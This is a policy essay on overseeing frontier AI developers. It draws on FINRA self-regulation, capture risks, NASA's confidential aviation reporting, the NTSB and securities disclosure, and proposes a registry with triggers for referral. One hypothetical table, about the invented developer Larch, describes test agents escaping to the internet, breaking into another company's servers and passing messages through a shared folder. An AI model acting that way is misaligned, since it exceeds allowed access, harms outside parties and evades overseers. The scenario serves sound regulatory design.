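Supporters see AI risk as a collective action problem, as Lawfare put it in April. A developer that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to a competitor that does not, so each has a reason to cut corners even if all would prefer to be careful. Rules that bind every developer remove that reason. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) adds that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. Industry funding also spares taxpayers the cost, which Fortune (2026) expected to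 appeal to the White House.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think such a body could be a reasonable answer if its designers protect its independence. FINRA's main protection has been a board with more public governors than industry ones. The three writers warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests change over time and pull the board away from its public purpose.

FINRA is trying to end the public majority. Its board has ten seats for industry, one for the chief executive and 11 to 14 for the public, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC on 2 November 2026 to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. The smallest board under the plan would have seven industry governors, five public ones and the chief executive.

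The public majority grew out of an earlier case of industry influence. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that the firms trading there had undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC's order required more public representation. FINRA replies that this conflict ended when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff control enforcement, and that the SEC still supervises them.

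That may be a fair argument for brokers. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, most of them too small to dominate it. A frontier AI body would have perhaps half a dozen important members, each with a strong interest in how it treated rivals' models. The FINRA request also shows that a regulated industry can keep asking for the removal of a safeguard long after the scandal that led to it.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore not rely on the board alone. They want money from outside the industry to pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", while developers pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Developers would have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a critical report.

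In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Graham Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory body could play only a narrow part in AI regulation and argues that it must not replace public oversight. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. The plan under review at the White House lends some support to that warning, since it would let Wall Street and Silicon Valley play a larger role together in setting safety standards, according to Claims Journal. Elizabeth Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants workers and civil society to take part as well.

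Steele's position is compatible with a private body that tests models and reports to a public regulator, but harder to reconcile with one whose approval decides what may go on sale. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that under closer public control a self-regulatory body starts to acquire the "approval requirements, appeals, procedures, and delays" it was meant to avoid. Some of that delay seems worth accepting when the body could block a competitor's product.

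*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens many established groups, including lawyers, teachers and doctors, who could press a central government regulator to protect their work from competition. A licence covering only catastrophic risks would give them less to ask for than one covering AI's effects in general.

### Political capture

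Officials can also use their discretion against a company the government dislikes. This differs from industry capture because the company is the victim, and because making officials more independent of industry does nothing to prevent it.

Licences have served this purpose before. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Nixon said privately that the newspaper's owner would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included his associates challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both licences, but the threat of losing them still harmed it. Its share price fell by more than half, and it spent over $1 million defending them.

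A frontier developer would need approvals far more often than a television station does, perhaps several times a year, so the threat would almost always be present. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which one court found to be unlawful punishment for criticism, suggests the danger is real. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. But leaving oversight to companies brings back the problem of industry influence. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticises the president's voluntary agreement with developers because it lets them define their own oversight.

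A registry gives a hostile official fewer powers to abuse, as long as the law requires it to accept every complete filing. Somebody could still leak the confidential documents it holds, and an official could demand endless corrections from one company while readily accepting its rivals' filings. Hadfield and colleagues proposed a power to remove developers from the register, which would give that official a much stronger threat.

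Some protections against industry capture make political capture easier. A president who can dismiss a regulator's leaders can remove one who has grown too friendly with developers, but can also remove one who refuses to punish the president's critics. Dividing seats equally between the parties, as on the Federal Election Commission, guards against one-sided enforcement but risks deadlock. Randomly assigning evaluators guards against industry capture without making political capture easier, because neither the developer nor the White House chooses who tests the model.

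## Dividing collection, investigation and judgement among separate bodies

Dividing the steps of oversight among several bodies can limit what a captured or hostile office can do. American aviation has done this for half a century, and American securities law has its own version. The danger is that one body receives a report but the next never acts on it.

### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

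The FAA, which regulates aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon concluded that people would be more open with someone other than their regulator. It therefore pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, has run since April 1976. NASA usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month of mistakes and near misses from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

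Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read every report within three to five days, according to NASA (2021), and can contact the reporter with questions. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff then remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and send alerts about hazards to organisations that can fix them. By April 2026 they had issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that staff do not verify reports and leave other authorities to investigate and decide whether to act.

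The protection for reporters is real but limited. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may not use these reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. It can still learn of the same event from another source, such as radar, and find that a pilot broke a rule. The pilot then escapes a fine or suspension only under four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
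- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

The FAA gives up little under these terms, since a fine does not do much to deter an unintentional mistake. A similar office could take reports from engineers at any AI developer, but anonymity would be harder to protect. Perhaps a dozen people know about a particular fault in an unreleased model, so an accurate description could identify the sender even without a name. The engineers would also need legal protection against dismissal.

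### Accident investigators who cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. Its investigators establish the probable cause, and the board can recommend that regulators, manufacturers and others make changes, but it cannot order them to.

Congress created the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and moved it out in 1974, because an investigation may find fault with the department itself. In June 2025, for example, the board blamed Boeing for a door plug that came off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, and named weak enforcement by the FAA, which is part of the department, as a contributing cause. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators can name a cause without deciding who pays.

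The US Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer in writing each recommendation it receives from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB then grades the answer and publishes the grade. Recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 closed recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The rates in *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) stay between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent from 1988 to 2008, probably because they are running totals.

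This is a high rate for a body that can only persuade, but it somewhat overstates the board's success because it leaves out open recommendations. At the end of 2025, the department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations with responses that the board considered unacceptable, including 60 at the FAA. That year the board closed 15 recommendations to the FAA, six of them as unacceptable. The rate also counts a small change to a manual the same as an expensive new safety system.

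On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Since 2021, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come too close more than 15,200 times, including 85 close calls, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026). The FAA and the industry had recorded these incidents in several systems, but nobody had analysed them together. After an earlier near miss, a working group had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA had done neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026).

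The FAA closed part of the route after the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March 2025. It has been slower to accept the board's other recommendations. The board made 33 recommendations to the FAA in its final report (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). In September 2026, the board judged 11 of the FAA's answers unacceptable (Shepardson, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, 2026).

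One of the disputed recommendations would require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, a system that shows crews where nearby aircraft are. It could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The head of the FAA said the agency could act on its own but would prefer direction from Congress. The Senate and the House had passed different bills, and the Senate's had fallen one vote short of passing in the House.

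### Disclosure, merit and fraud in securities law

Securities law divides the work differently. As the first section described, SEC staff check a company's disclosures before it sells new shares, but do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The original draft of the Securities Act of 1933 included tests of an investment's merit, but the final version dropped them in favour of full disclosure, according to the Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *A Brief History of Securities Regulation*.

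Many states kept their own merit tests. Their officials assessed an offering's risk or financial soundness before anyone could sell it in the state, because they thought an offering could be fraudulent even if its numbers and graphs were fully disclosed (*State Securities Regulation*). Other states accepted federal registration as sufficient (Jennings et al., 1986, *The Demise of State Blue Sky Laws*).

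Critics called merit review paternalistic, and one of its best-known decisions supported their argument. In 1980 Massachusetts regulators blocked Apple's first public share offering in the state because they considered it too risky. Apple later succeeded, but that does not show how many bad investments the reviewers kept out. In 1996 Congress barred states from judging the merits of shares listed on national exchanges. Most state securities laws still have merit or similar requirements, according to the Heritage Foundation, but they now apply mainly to smaller offerings.

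The SEC's enforcement division, which is separate from the staff who review filings, investigates false statements and can take companies to court. Prosecutors handle crimes, and investors can sue for their losses. A company cannot use the staff's review of its filing as a defence, and it is illegal to tell buyers that the SEC has approved an investment's merits. An AI law could easily include a similar ban to stop developers from presenting registration as approval.

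Companies have less protection than the pilots who write to NASA. They file anyway because they cannot otherwise sell shares to the general public, but their lawyers write cautiously and list every risk they can think of. Partly because companies were afraid to make forecasts, Congress shielded many forecasts from private lawsuits in 1995 if they carried suitable warnings.

### Candour against punishment

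The clearest evidence that punishment discourages reporting comes from air traffic control. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet taking off in poor visibility at Amsterdam had to stop because a tug was towing another airliner across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers then reported half as many incidents, according to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, as cited by Moxon in *Flight International*.

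Denmark changed its rules in the other direction. Danish pilots had risked prosecution over their own reports, which the press could obtain. From August 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory, banned officials from disclosing the reports and ruled out prosecutions based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records that reports of operational problems in flight rose by more than 75 per cent. Controllers also began to report many problems that officials had not heard about, and the authorities acted on a pattern of near-intrusions onto runways.

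Both figures come from organisations that favoured protecting reporters, and neither has a comparison group. Denmark also made reporting compulsory at the same time, which may account for part of the rise. But the two countries changed their treatment of reporters in opposite directions, and the number of reports changed as expected each time, so the effect is probably real. The figures don't show whether more reports led to fewer accidents.

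The opposite worry is that protected reports change nothing. The FAA had records of close calls near Reagan National, but it failed to analyse them properly, did not act on the warnings it received and left the helicopter route where it was. Confidentiality did not cause this, because the agency was free to use the data to redesign the airspace. Protection should therefore cover the reporter while leaving officials free, or preferably obliged, to deal with the hazard.

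A company with no protection for reporting an incident faces the same calculation as Gujarat's auditors. Suppose an honest report has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a $1 million penalty, and officials have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a concealed incident. A company that cares only about fines will then report only if the penalty for concealment exceeds $6 million, six times the maximum for a first violation in California or New York. Legislators could raise the penalty for concealment, improve the chance of detection by protecting whistleblowers, or reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly.

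Full immunity would be too generous to a company. A pilot who reports a slip usually admits a personal mistake, and would have died in any crash it caused. An AI developer profits from the system it reports on, and could use immunity to avoid paying for precautions. The FAA's conditions suggest a compromise in which a developer that reports a first, inadvertent breach within days avoids a fine but still has to fix the fault. Individual engineers could receive stronger protection.

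### Separating the people who define, build and run the tests

The previous section outlined how Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would keep industry money away from an AI regulator's standards. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, they divide the technical work into three functions and suggest who could perform each:

| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications: deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean | A body free of industry money | Neutral, non-industry funders |
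| Infrastructure: building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks | AI developers |
| Evaluation: testing the models | Institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND paired with a civil liberties group | Not specified |

The division makes sense because developers have the most to gain from influencing the definition of "safe". They could still influence it somewhat through the tools they pay for, since evaluators will find it easiest to run the tests that the shared tools support. The specification writers would also need to hear quickly from evaluators when a test stops working, which is harder across three organisations than within one.

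The three writers also propose tiered access to information. The public would see unclassified ratings, each developer would receive confidential findings about its own models, and a small group with security clearance would handle details of dangerous capabilities. They want these tiers in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

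The plan does not specify who acts on a bad result, which is where a divided system most needs a clear rule. A government supervisor could act, and Lawfare lists the powers it would need over a self-regulatory body for AI, including approving the body's rules, hearing appeals and enforcing the rules if the body failed to. The SEC has experience of such supervision but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models. The Cato Institute objects to treating auditing, investigation, adjudication and enforcement as a single package, because each raises different constitutional problems. That is a good reason for a statute to assign each power separately.

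### Triggers for passing on a case

NASA's staff refer reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names attached in both cases. They do not have to decide whether a report is serious enough to refer, and anyone who files can find out the rule in advance.

An AI registry could use the same kind of trigger, sending a case to an adjudicator when a particular fact appears in a filing. Suitable facts might include an injury, unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, a report more than 30 days late, or an independent test score that differs from the developer's by more than the margin of error. A clerk can recognise all of these. A vaguer trigger, such as "serious concern", would give the registry discretion it may lack the expertise to use, and developers would lobby over it.

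An automatic trigger would stop New York's DIGIT office from choosing whether to pass reports to the Attorney General. It would not make the recipient act, as the FDA's record on missing trial results shows, so the adjudicator should also have to decide what to do by a deadline and publish its reasons. The trigger should open an inquiry without implying guilt, or developers will word their incident reports to avoid triggering one.

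### From an incident report to a corrective order

The table shows how an arrangement that no country yet has would handle an incident at Larch, the invented developer. The incident resembles the Hugging Face break-in that Narayan describes.

| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larch's engineers | Discover that agents testing an unreleased model have reached the internet and entered another company's servers. They stop the test and save the logs. |
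| 3 | Larch | Files an incident report and ticks the box for unauthorised access to an outside system. |
| 3 | Registry | Checks that the form is complete. The ticked box is a trigger, so staff send the report to the investigators and the regulator. |
| 4 | Regulator | Suspends similar tests at Larch for 14 days. |
| 10 | Investigators | Find that the agents exchanged messages through a shared storage folder. The registry warns other developers without naming Larch. |
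| 18 | Independent panel | Reviews the evidence and extends the suspension until day 45. |
| 30 | Investigators | Publish the cause and recommend an outside check of isolation before any such test. |
| 45 | Regulator | Having heard Larch's reply, finds that it broke a commitment in its safety framework. Issues a corrective order that bars these tests until an evaluator confirms the fix. |
| 60 | Independent evaluator | Tries to repeat the escape, fails, and reports this to the regulator. |
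| 61 | Regulator | Lifts the order. The registry publishes a summary. |

Larch could challenge the order in court, and the order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. The revised FRONTIER Act would create the power to issue corrective orders like this one.

The investigators and the regulator can share the logs, which Larch has to keep in any case, but not what its engineers say in interviews. The engineers will speak more freely to investigators if the regulator cannot use their statements to punish them.

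Larch could also defeat the arrangement on day 3 by leaving the box blank. The company whose servers the agents entered might notice the intrusion, so the registry should accept reports from victims as well as developers. A fault that stayed inside Larch would have no outside victim, so only an employee could reveal it.

### Starting with a registry and adding judgement later

Supporters of a registry expect to learn from its files which rules are worth enforcing later. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy give some support to starting cautiously. They think any early evaluations should carry only "provisional confidence", and they would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring before certifying a model based on one test.

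Brokers' self-regulation is a precedent for adding powers later. It began in the 1930s with limited federal supervision. According to the Cato Institute (2026), experience exposed gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change the self-regulators' rules and review their disciplinary decisions.

That took more than three decades, which would be far too slow for AI. The merit tests that Congress dropped in 1933 never entered federal law. Disclosure may have been the better choice for shares, because investors can read a filing and decide not to buy. People harmed by a pathogen made with a model's help have no such choice, so disclosure's success in securities law is weak evidence that it would be enough for catastrophic risks.

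The fear that a registry would become a permanent substitute is therefore reasonable. Once it exists, legislators can point to it when voters ask what they have done about AI, and developers will have an established system to defend. A new power would need another vote, probably against organised opposition. Even after 67 people died near Washington, the first aviation bill that followed failed in the House, despite unanimous support in the Senate. The NTSB still has no power to give orders, though Congress intended this.

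A statute could reduce the risk by creating both stages at once. The registry would open immediately, and the adjudicator's powers would take effect on a fixed date, perhaps two years later, unless legislators voted to postpone them. The tests may still be too poor by then to support decisions about whether a model is safe. That is a good reason to delay prior approval, but a much weaker reason to delay penalties for false filings or orders to fix a fault that has already caused an incident, since these depend mainly on records of what happened. Legislators could introduce those powers first and make any later licensing power conditional on a published review of how often the tests give the wrong answer.
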